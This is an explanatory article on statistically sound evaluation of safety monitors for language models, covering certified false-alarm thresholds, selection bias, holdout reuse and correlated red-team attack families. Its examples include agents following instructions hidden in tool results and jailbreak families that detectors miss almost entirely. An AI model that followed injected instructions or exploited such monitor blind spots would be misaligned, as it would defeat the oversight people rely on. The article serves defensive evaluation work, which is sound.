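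The developer can turn the limit into a tuning rule by choosing the largest *r* whose limit fits the false-alarm budget, since a larger *r* lowers the threshold and so catches more attacks. If even *r* = 1 does not fit, the developer sets no threshold. This happens in the running example, where raising the threshold to 0.93, the highest benign score, only lowers the limit to 2.95%, above the 1% budget.

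At *r* = 1, the chance that the true rate exceeds a budget *α* is (1 − *α*)ᵐ. This has to be 5% or less, so

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *α*),

which is roughly 3/*α*. The last column below gives the number of cases needed before the developer can use the second-highest score, which flags one benign case.

| False-alarm budget | Minimum benign cases | Minimum with one alarm among them |
|---|---|---|
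| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With only 100 benign cases, the developer could relax the budget to 5%, which the original threshold of 0.88 satisfies. Keeping the 1% budget and moving the threshold to 0.93 would give 63% confidence instead of 95%. To keep both the 1% budget and 95% confidence, the developer needs another 199 benign cases, which are usually much easier to find than attacks.

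*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a cruder limit that needs far more data. It adds a margin of √(log(2/*δ*)/(2*m*)) to the nominal rate, where *m* is the number of benign cases and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. With 100 cases and *δ* = 5%, the margin is 13.6 points, so the limit for the threshold of 0.88 is 14.6% instead of 4.66%. Meeting a 1% budget would take more than 18,000 benign cases. But the inequality behind this margin covers every threshold at once, so the limit still holds if the developer picks the rank after seeing the scores.

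### Neyman-Pearson classification

The rule comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to minimise one kind of error while keeping the other below a fixed limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, made it work with any classifier that produces a score. They train the classifier on all the cases of one class and half of the class whose errors they want to limit, then use the other half to set the threshold by rank. A developer whose monitor already exists can skip the training and use every benign case for the threshold. (Their article gives the minimum as 45 cases for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% budget at 90%, but the two numbers are the wrong way round.)

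Tuning a threshold in the ordinary way does not guarantee that its true false-positive rate stays within the chosen limit. In their first simulation, Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them benign. Benign scores followed a normal distribution, and the other class had a mean two standard deviations higher, as in the earlier example of a monitor with 37% detection at a true 1% false-positive rate. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign cases. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%.

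Five-fold cross-validation did no better. It measured each candidate threshold's false-alarm rate in each of five parts and averaged the results. Because no model is refitted, the average over five equal parts is the same as the rate on the whole set, so the method picks the same threshold as before. The cross-fitting described earlier, which sets each threshold on the other parts, would have given a better estimate of the rate, but a threshold that is right on average still exceeds its false-alarm budget about half the time. The rank rule kept the true rate below 5% in at least 95% of datasets. With 500 benign cases, it allows 16 false alarms instead of 25.

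### Guarantees on average and with high probability

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose a threshold so that the error rate on a new case stays within budget on average over all the sets of cases the developer might have drawn. For false alarms, their rule is to take the lowest threshold for which

(benign cases flagged + 1)/(*m* + 1) ≤ budget.

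The added 1 counts the new case as a false alarm. The threshold flags *r* − 1 benign cases, so the left-hand side is the expected rate *r*/(*m* + 1). With 100 cases and a 1% budget, only *r* = 1 qualifies, which gives a threshold of 0.93 and an expected rate of 0.99%.

A single threshold can do worse than that average. When the threshold is the highest of 100 benign scores, its true false-positive rate is above 1% in 37% of benign sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) warn in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that an average guarantee still allows an unusual set of cases to cause errors on nearly all future ones. They address this with the Beta distribution above, which shows how far one set's result is likely to be from the average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives the stronger guarantee with one number for the error budget and another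 for the confidence. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) extend it to other measures of error in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*.

The table shows how many benign cases each rule lets the developer flag under a 1% budget.

| Benign cases | In-sample rate at most 1% | At most 1% on average | At most 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | no threshold |
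| 299 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

The stronger guarantee reduces the share of attacks caught. For the normally distributed scores above, the threshold certified at 95% confidence would catch an average of 21% of attacks with 299 benign cases, 27% with 1,000 and 35% with 10,000. The exact threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, if it were known, would catch 37%.

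The average guarantee requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Gao notes that the 95% limit also requires independent cases. When the developer refits a model in each round, the stronger standard also favors *K*-fold over leave-one-out. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) finds that a *K*-fold version of conformal prediction has a guarantee for the particular dataset in hand, while the leave-one-out version has none without further assumptions.

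Conformal risk control can't certify a threshold that maximises Youden's J, because it works only for errors that never increase as the threshold moves in one direction. Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, so a measure that combines the two can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the method is applied to such measures, the average error can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit was set for it.

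Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied both kinds of guarantee to monitors that score a language model's output as it appears. They counted one alarm anywhere in an output as an alarm on the whole output. On two collections of harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within budget under both rules. Detection depended on the underlying classifier. It was close to 100% with one trained for that collection, but stayed below 80% with the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard on human red-team conversations.

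### Why missed attacks are harder to limit

The same arithmetic works for missed attacks, with attack scores in place of benign ones. Suppose the developer has 50 attacks and wants to miss at most 10% of attacks, with 95% confidence. The table of minimum sizes shows that 46 cases are enough to allow one error, so the developer can set the threshold just below the second-lowest attack score. That threshold misses one attack in the test set, and the 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is below 10%.

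Schirmer and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for misses, and say they know of no other monitoring tool for language models that offers a guarantee on missed detections. In their test on mathematics problems, where an "unsafe" output is a wrong answer, the miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. Tong and colleagues had earlier limited the miss rate for the start of state-led mass killings, which occurred in 60 of 6,365 historical observations. They concluded that 20% might be a reasonable upper limit on the miss rate, at 90% confidence, for analysts willing to accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.

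Red-team cases can rarely be treated as a random sample of future attacks, although the same assumption is reasonable for the problems in a mathematics benchmark. A developer can draw benign cases at random from logged conversations, but attacks come from people or models searching for weaknesses, and nobody draws them from a defined population.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that exists only relative to a threat model. The threat model must define what counts as a successful attack, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and what resources and methods they have. According to the paper, red-teaming studies often leave much of this unspecified and go straight to collecting prompts and reporting rates. Suppose 30 of the developer's 50 attacks are attempts to extract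 weapons instructions and 20 are attempts to steal data. The 10% limit then applies to future attacks with the same 60/40 mix. An attacker interested only in stealing data faces a different miss rate, which the limit doesn't cover.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much an average guarantee can weaken when new cases come from a different source. If all cases are independent, the average error rate can exceed its target by at most about twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. A distance of 0.05 could therefore put the error rate up to about ten percentage points over its target. For attacks nobody has seen yet, the distance is unknown and could be close to 1, in which case the bound is useless.

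A guarantee on false alarms does not fill this gap. It would hold equally well for a monitor that missed every attack.

### Counting alarms per task

The limit also depends on what the developer counts as one benign case. Gao's figure of 40.1% per task, for ten scores with a 5% false-alarm rate each, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ and assumes that the scores are independent. With 20 scores, it would be 64.2%. Scores within a task are usually related, so the true rate may be quite different. If how they are related is unknown, the rate per task for ten scores could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do.

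Gao solves this by treating the whole task as one case and giving it its highest score. This handles any dependence within a task and needs less data. To keep the rate per task at 5% by controlling individual scores, a developer would need a rate of about 0.51% per score, even if all ten were independent. Certifying that rate would take 585 independent scores, whereas certifying 5% per task takes 59 independent tasks.

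### Certified thresholds on test data

Gao tested this method in four settings, with budgets of 5% and 10% and 95% confidence. In the first setting, the monitor classified inputs as high-stakes or not. In the second, it predicted whether a language model would refuse a request.

The third setting used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. The monitor predicted whether the agent would follow the hidden instructions. A case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm meant an alarm on any attempt in which the agent did not follow the hidden instructions. In the fourth setting, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicted whether an agent using business software in a browser would fail its task.

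For both agent benchmarks, Gao fixed the model, features and tuning rule in advance and locked the thresholds before using the test data once, without replacing failed runs. The other two analyses were retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks. The table gives the results for the main activation probe in each setting.

| Setting | Benign cases | AUROC | Budget | Rank | Upper limit | False-positive rate on test | Detection on test |
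|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 5% | 1 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| | | | 10% | 3 | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 5% | 12 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| | | | 10% | 28 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 2 | 4.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| | | | 10% | 5 | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Web agent | 23 | 0.874 | 5% or 10% | none | none | no threshold | no threshold |

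The AgentDojo threshold for the 10% budget had an upper limit of 8.9% on its false-positive rate, yet it flagged 14 of the 75 benign test cases, or 18.7%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even though the 95% guarantee allows for occasional failures. A threshold set at the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores should flag an average of 3.7 of 75 new benign cases from the same source. Gao calculates that the chance of flagging 14 or more is 0.17%, allowing for random variation in both the threshold and the test cases. The calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, and their scores evidently had different distributions. A comparison monitor that used text and task information but no activations flagged 15 of the 75, so the problem was not specific to the probe.

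The web-agent setting had only 23 independent benign cases for setting a threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor with no threshold raises no alarms, and Gao warns against presenting the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. Counting every score as a separate case would have hidden the shortage, because the test runs alone included 2,237 scored browser actions.

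High AUROC did not ensure good detection. Gao had required at least 80% detection at both the 5% and 10% budgets, and no monitor achieved it. The monitor with the best AUROC for high-stakes inputs, 0.957, combined text and activations, but it caught only 64% of those inputs at the 5% budget. On AgentDojo, the probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and only four at 10%.

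The guarantee accounts for part of the lost detection. In the refusal setting, an uncertified threshold aimed at a 10% false-positive rate raised detection from 77.8% to 81.3%, but its false-positive rate on the test data was 11.4%. At the 5% limit, dropping the guarantee raised detection only to 74.8%, so most of the shortfall there came from the probe's inability to separate the two groups. Training a probe for low false-positive rates gave mixed results. One probe lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% limit to 81.1%, while another, aimed at the 5% limit, reduced detection to 57.4%.

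An acceptable overall rate can also hide a high rate for one group of users. At the 5% budget on AgentDojo, the text-based comparison monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms were on tasks in the messaging application Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. The guarantee covers the average over all tasks. Certifying each application separately would require enough independent benign cases from each.

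Gao states several further limits. AgentDojo had 38 positive test cases, two fewer than the minimum set in advance, and covered one type of attack in four small groups of tasks. Both agent studies used a single layer of one language model. The guarantees do not cover attackers who adapt to the monitor, and Gao did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking actions. The four settings were not a random sample of monitoring problems, so they cannot show how often certified thresholds fail in practice.

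## What if the prompt, the features or the monitor itself was chosen on the same cases?

The guarantees above hold only if the developer finalized the monitor before scoring the cases that set its threshold. Developers usually tune much more than the threshold. With a prompted monitor, they try several wordings of the prompt. With an activation probe, they choose which layer of the monitored model it reads, which checkpoint (saved stage of training) to keep, and how to pool thousands of token scores into one score for a conversation. They may also choose among several finished monitors.

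The choice of prompt, features or monitor can matter more than the threshold. On very long prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of attacks. A version that took the highest value of a moving average missed under 2%, but it flagged 14% of benign long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

If the developer chose the prompt, features or monitor by comparing results on the test cases, cross-fitting the threshold does not remove the optimistic bias from that choice. Each round sets a new threshold without the left-out cases, but the developer picked the monitor partly because it did well on those cases.

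### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a monitor, each with a fixed threshold and a true detection rate of 70%. On 50 attacks, a version catches 35 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 catches 40.8 on average, so the developer would report a detection rate of about 82% for a monitor whose true rate is 70%.

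The table gives the expected detection rate of the best version for different numbers of versions and attacks.

| Versions compared | 50 attacks | 200 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| 100 | 85% | 78% | 74% |

A developer can easily reach 100 versions, since five layers, four pooling rules and five checkpoints already give that many combinations.

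Real versions make correlated errors because some attacks are hard for all of them. If every pair of versions has correlation *ρ* in which attacks they catch, the gap is multiplied by about √(1 − *ρ*), because shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would show about 78%, and with 0.9 about 74%. The developer can estimate the correlation by counting the attacks on which two versions disagree. Out of 50 attacks, independent versions would disagree on about 21, and versions with a correlation of 0.9 on about two.

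Versions usually also differ in their true detection rates, so picking the one with the highest score does some good. If the true rates varied as much as the chance errors in measuring them, roughly half of the top version's measured lead over the average would be real. The developer should still pick that version but should not report the score that got it picked.

If the developer lists every candidate before scoring any cases, a stricter confidence limit can account for choosing among them. To have 95% confidence in all 20 thresholds at once, the limit for each one must have a 0.25% chance of failing instead of 5%. Under a 1% false-alarm budget, this raises the minimum number of benign cases from 299 to 597. With 2,500 candidates the minimum would be 1,077, so the number of cases needed grows much more slowly than the list.

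### Repeating every choice inside each fold

Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of monitor. With 50 attacks, 100 benign cases and 20 candidates, it works as follows:

1. Divide the cases into five parts, each with 10 attacks and 20 benign cases, and set one part aside.
2. Use only the other 40 attacks and 80 benign cases to compare the 20 candidates, normally by a second, inner round of cross-fitting. Pick the best candidate.
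3. Set the winner's threshold on those same 120 cases.
4. Apply that monitor and threshold to the part set aside, and record the alarms.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four parts, and pool the results.
6. To get the monitor for deployment, run the whole selection once more on all 150 cases.

In the example with 20 equally good versions, this gives 70% on average, because the attacks that test each winner were not used to choose it. The winner may differ from round to round. The developer uses the inner round to choose a version and takes the reported figure from the outer one.

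Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias that results from leaving out the outer round. They simulated datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 random measurements per sample. The classes did not really differ, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. For each dataset, they tuned a classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. This error averaged 37.8% for one kind of classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the datasets, it was more than 20 percentage points below the true 50%.

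Nested cross-validation estimated the first classifier's error at 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. A likely cause is the class imbalance from leaving one sample out, which Austin and colleagues studied. Varma and Simon attribute the gap to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, since the true error is 50% whatever the sample size. On data with a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate for the second classifier was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

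The bias is usually smaller on real data with a clear signal. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested a classifier that had only two settings to tune, using 13 benchmark datasets. On all 13, choosing the settings once on all the data and then cross-validating with them gave a lower error estimate than retuning in every fold. The differences ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and were statistically significant on 11 datasets. Many were as large as the typical difference between competing learning methods.

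A biased test can favour some candidates over others even when all of them take the same test. Cawley and Talbot examined a popular shortcut that tunes on the first five random splits of a dataset and reuses the median settings for all the others. On five of the 13 benchmarks, it favoured one method significantly more than another. Methods most prone to overfitting during tuning gain most from such shortcuts, so a monitor tuned through an extensive search may beat a simple baseline because the test inflates its score more.

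*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns against reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants. It also describes nested cross-validation as too computationally demanding and hard to interpret for choosing between whole methods. Computation is less of a problem for finished monitors, because every round can reuse their saved scores. Retraining a probe in every round takes more work.

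### Choices that a person makes after reading the cases

Suppose the developer reads all 50 attacks, notices that the monitor misses several that spread a harmful request over many messages, and adds a sentence to the prompt about judging the conversation as a whole. To repeat this choice inside a fold, the developer would have to write the prompt again knowing only 40 of the attacks, which is impossible after reading all 50. The new sentence may well improve the monitor, but the developer can no longer use these 50 attacks to measure by how much.

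Cawley and Talbot describe the same problem in studies that begin with interactive tuning on all the data. The chosen settings then partly reflect cases that later serve as test data, and re-splitting the data does not remove that influence.

The developer could have five people write prompts, each seeing only one fold's tuning cases. A language model with fixed instructions for improving prompts could also do this, starting fresh in each round. Either approach makes the step repeatable, but the result applies to that way of writing prompts, not to the particular prompt the developer wrote after reading all the cases.

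### Using one held-out set many times

A held-out set that nobody reads avoids this problem the first time the developer tests on it. If the developer then changes the monitor in response to the result and tests again on the same set, the set starts to act as tuning data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the bias can be even with plenty of data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a simple classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Cross-validating the correlations would not have helped, because they would still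 have chosen the attributes and tested the classifier on the same data.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that answers the analyst's questions so that the analyst never sees the held-out set directly. For each question, such as how accurate a new classifier is, it compares the answers from the training and held-out sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised margin, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and counts this towards a fixed limit. It stops answering once the limit is reached. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

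The method suits large datasets. With the constants in the main theorem, it takes more than a million held-out cases to guarantee that 20 answers are within ten points with 95% probability, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 cases and a margin of four points. But with 50 attacks, the standard deviation of sampling error is about 6.5 points, so chance differences would often exceed four points and use up the budget.

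A simpler method from the same paper, limiting how much the developer learns, is more practical for small sets. If a colleague keeps the held-out cases and answers only "pass" or "fail", five answers can form at most 32 different sequences, so the developer can end up with at most 32 different monitors. The correction for a list of candidates then applies as if the list had 32 entries. Under a 1% false-alarm budget, that requires at least 643 benign cases.

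Repeated testing has sometimes done less harm than this theory might suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models with the highest original accuracy tended to lose the least, and the ranking barely changed. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were slightly harder. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for someone reporting a detection rate, because accuracy still fell on the new images.

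*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set during a competition, and a private part decides the final ranking. In the competitions scored by accuracy, even the top submissions typically did less than one percentage point worse on the private part. The exceptions included one competition with a public test set of 90 cases and another whose roughly 4,000 cases came from only seven people.

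Red-team sets resemble those exceptions more than they resemble the typical competition. Among the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the smallest public test set had 3,171 cases. At the same accuracy, the chance error on a set of 50 attacks is about eight times as large. Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that many submissions came from the same standard software, and correlated entries give contestants fewer chances to score well by luck.

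### The search behind Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues' 2026 study of probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks shows how many choices can precede a reported error rate.

| Choice | Options compared | Data used to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point for training | 100 per probe design | Validation |
| Probe design, by automated search | About 2,500 | Validation, plus some long-prompt evaluation data |
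| Probe for the later experiments | 13 designs | Test results |
| Prompt for the language-model monitors | 9 | Test data, according to the text |
| Weights in the error measure | 2 | Earlier results |

No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. This separation matters when choosing a probe's starting point. Averaged over ten probe designs, the weighted error on the test data was 4.9% for a middling starting point, 4.1% for the one that did best on validation data, and 2.8% for the one that did best on the test data. Not all of the gap between 4.1% and 2.8% is optimism, because choosing on the test data would also have suited the probe to the test sets' different distribution.

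For the automated search, Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. The resulting probes improved less on the test data than on the validation data. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early progress came from lucky starting points, which is the best-of-twenty effect on a larger scale. They reduced this effect by training each design from several starting points.

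The AlphaEvolve search also received feedback from some long-prompt data that the researchers otherwise used only for evaluation. They retrained the winning designs on the final training data. The designs also did well on another model and other datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that contamination was not significant. That check is weak evidence about long prompts because the other datasets contain material such as news and ethics questions. The figure most open to doubt is the final AlphaEvolve probe's 4.8% miss rate on long-prompt attacks, compared with 88% for the attention probe that the search started from.

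They picked the probe for their later experiments after seeing the test results, but not by taking the lowest error. Its weighted error was 2.64%, and they passed over a design with 2.50% because that design's results varied more between starting points. The selection therefore probably added little optimism to this figure. The prompts added little too. Some of the eight new ones included instructions meant to correct mistakes that classifiers had made on particular examples, but none beat the original on both error rates, and the original stayed in use. (The caption of the figure with these results describes the data as training data.)

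The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the earlier setting let too many through. This was a human judgement, so cross-validation could not repeat it within each fold. One of their own probes had the lowest error under the old weights, but a prompted Gemini model had the lowest under the new ones, so the change did not favour their own method. They published both sets of results, so readers can check this.

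### Why adding regressors is easier to correct

An analyst pricing an option also chooses settings, such as the number of functions in the regression. Extra flexibility can do similar harm in machine learning and option pricing. On a heart-disease dataset, Cawley and Talbot gave a classifier a separate setting for each of 13 inputs instead of one shared setting. The cross-validation score used for tuning improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), but the error on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. In the interest-rate swap example, going from 28 to 66 functions raised the ordinary price without improving the exercise rule.

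The analyst can count the regression's *M* fitted coefficients, and leave-one-out refits them for every path. That is why look-ahead bias shrinks roughly in proportion to *M*/*N* and one formula can remove nearly all of it. Picking the best of several equally good monitors creates a bias that shrinks only with the square root of the number of attacks, so doubling the attacks reduces it by 29% instead of 50%. The correction also depends on how many versions the developer tried, and the developer may have no record of the abandoned prompts.

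An analyst who tries several sets of functions and reports the highest price is making the same kind of selection as the monitor developer. But the analyst can check whether the winning set was just lucky by simulating new paths and valuing the option on them.

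## What goes wrong when red-team cases are variants of one another?

Red-team cases are usually related, unlike simulated price paths, which are independent because the analyst draws fresh random numbers for each one. People retry successful attacks with small changes and copy each other, and an automated tool may put hundreds of requests into one template. This produces attack families, which are sets of cases that share a template, author, method or starting example. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes nearly all of the optimism when cases are independent, but it can fail when a close variant of the left-out case stays in the tuning set.

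*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies attacks in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. The game's records contain 271,378 distinct attack texts. Grouping near-copies left 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 texts.

Variants also tend to get caught or missed together. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training). At a single threshold on Llama-3, one detector caught 95.6% of 500 prompts from the AutoDAN attack but only 0.2% of 500 prompts from SAA, an attack that appends an optimised string of text to a template. All 500 SAA prompts made the same underlying request.

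Benign cases can be related too. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) built 3,433 of 5,441 test and training prompts, both benign and malicious, from 12 task templates and 48 short documents. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) checked 18 public datasets for overlap and found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, were exact duplicates across datasets.

### Fifty cases counted twice

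Suppose a developer's 100 benign cases consist of 50 distinct cases that each appear twice, and the developer sets the threshold at their highest score. No case scores above it, so the in-sample false-positive rate is 0%.

Leave-one-out also gives 0%. When the developer leaves out one copy of the highest-scoring case, the other copy stays in, so the threshold doesn't change. The left-out copy's score equals the threshold, so it raises no alarm.

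If the developer leaves out both copies together, the threshold drops to the next-highest score and both copies raise an alarm. No other pair raises an alarm when left out, so the estimate is two in 100, or 2%. The ranking formula for 50 distinct cases gives an expected rate on new cases of 1/51, or 1.96%.

Five-fold cross-fitting with a random split does only slightly better than leave-one-out. The top two copies land in the same fold in about one split in five, so the average estimate is about 0.4%. The formulas for independent cases also fail. With *m* = 100, they give an expected rate of 0.99% and a 95% upper limit of 2.95%, but the correct limit is 5.8% because only 50 of the cases are distinct.

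Exact copies are easy to find and delete. Near-copies are harder to find, and their scores differ slightly. When the developer leaves out the higher-scoring twin, the lower-scoring one sets the threshold and the left-out case raises an alarm. Leave-one-out therefore gives 1%, which is still only half the true rate, and the error grows with larger families.

| 100 benign cases, threshold at the highest score | In-sample | Leave-one-out | Whole groups left out | Expected on a new, unrelated case |
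|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 50 exact pairs | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 50 pairs of near-copies | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 10 families of 10 near-copies | 0% | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |

If the developer sets the threshold to meet a false-alarm budget, it depends only on the benign cases, so related attacks make the estimated detection rate less precise but don't bias it upward. If the developer instead picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which depends on the attacks too, related attacks can also bias the estimate.

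### The effective number of attacks

Suppose *n* attacks come in families of *b* attacks each, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the outcomes (caught or missed) of two attacks in the same family. The variance of the detection rate is then 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be for independent attacks, because each attack's outcome is correlated with those of *b* − 1 others. The *n* attacks are therefore only as informative as

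*n*/(1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

Tehabsim and colleagues' results for 12 attack families on Llama-3 give a rough estimate of about 0.4 for *ρ*, the variance of detection rates between families divided by the variance of a single outcome. The other three language models they tested give similar values. These families are broad methods that mostly cover many different requests, so near-copies of a single prompt would probably have a higher correlation.

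The table applies the formula to the 50 attacks in the running example.

| How the 50 attacks are related | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 families of 2 | 42 | 36 | 28 |
| 10 families of 5 | 28 | 19 | 12 |
| 5 families of 10 | 18 | 11 | 6 |

With ten families of five attacks and a correlation of 0.4 within each family, the 50 attacks provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. This increases the 95% margin of error on the developer's 80% detection rate from about 11 percentage points to 18.

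Writing more variants of the same attacks soon adds little to the effective sample size. With ten families of attacks and a correlation of 0.4 between cases in the same family, it can never exceed 25, even if an automated tool produces a thousand variants of each attack. It can keep growing if new families are added.

The formula assumes that families are equal in size. Uneven families reduce the effective sample size further. If 30 of the 50 attacks are variants of one jailbreak and the other 20 are unrelated, a correlation of 0.4 between the variants gives an effective sample size of about six, because the large family accounts for most of the average.

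### Leaving out whole families

The usual remedy is grouped cross-validation, in which the developer assigns whole families to the parts instead of individual cases. In the running example, with ten families of five cases each, each of the five parts would contain two attack families. The developer would also group benign cases by template. In each round, the developer then sets the threshold without using any relatives of the cases being tested.

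Leaving out whole templates instead of single cases can change the estimated false-positive rate even when the developer fixes the threshold's rank. With the threshold at the second-highest of 100 benign scores, ordinary leave-one-out always gives an estimate of 2%. Suppose the three highest scores, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.81, all come from cases built on one template. When the developer leaves out that template, the threshold falls below all three scores, so all three cases raise false alarms and the estimate is 3%.

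Grouped cross-validation estimates how well the tuning procedure would work on a new family of cases produced by the same process, such as the same red team using the same tools. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) advise choosing an evaluation method based on how the model will be used. If new cases will come from the groups already in the data, ordinary cross-validation is appropriate instead.

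*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) shows that cross-validation is unbiased, even when cases are correlated, if the left-out cases are related to the tuning cases in the same way that future cases will be. The duplicate example breaks this condition because every left-out case has a copy in the tuning set, but a new case would not.

Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the condition to any measure of error and derive the size of the bias for many of them. For the share of wrong verdicts, the bias is twice the difference between the covariance of label and verdict for a left-out case and the same covariance for a future case. Look-ahead bias is a covariance of the same kind. Leaving out a case stops it from directly influencing its own verdict, but some of that influence can remain through its variants.

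Real attackers use both old and new attacks. In Tensor Trust, Chen and colleagues found that 23.2% of the successful hijacks they analysed used text the attacker had received from another player before first using it. A developer could therefore report two detection rates, one for repeats of known attacks, from ordinary cross-validation, and one for new attack families, from grouped cross-validation.

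Ordinary and grouped cross-validation sometimes give similar answers. Hornung and colleagues compared them in simulations with 10 or 50 groups. When all the inputs varied freely within groups, ordinary cross-validation understated the error only slightly with 10 groups and not noticeably with 50. When one input was identical for every member of a group, the gap between the two methods was often considerable. Hornung and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger gaps partly because every case in a group had the same label. Attack families usually have both features, since their members share wording and are all attacks.

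### Deciding which cases belong together

The most reliable way to define groups is to record each case's origin, including its author, template, tool and starting example, when creating the case. Without these records, the developer has to infer the groups from the text of the cases.

Removing exact duplicates is not enough. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, combined jailbreaks from nine sources, removed duplicates and confirmed that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. On a random split, the best of their cheap text classifiers did about as well as a fine-tuned language model. When they withheld five whole sources for testing, none of the cheap classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.43. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real attacks, and its maximum is 1.)

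*Gate AI* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a prompt-security benchmark. The rule groups two prompts if they came from the same parent prompt or if their texts are at least 80% similar, measured by shared five-character sequences. The gap between the ordinary and grouped scores estimates how much related cases inflate the result. If the rule finds no related cases, each prompt forms its own group and the comparison can't measure this inflation.

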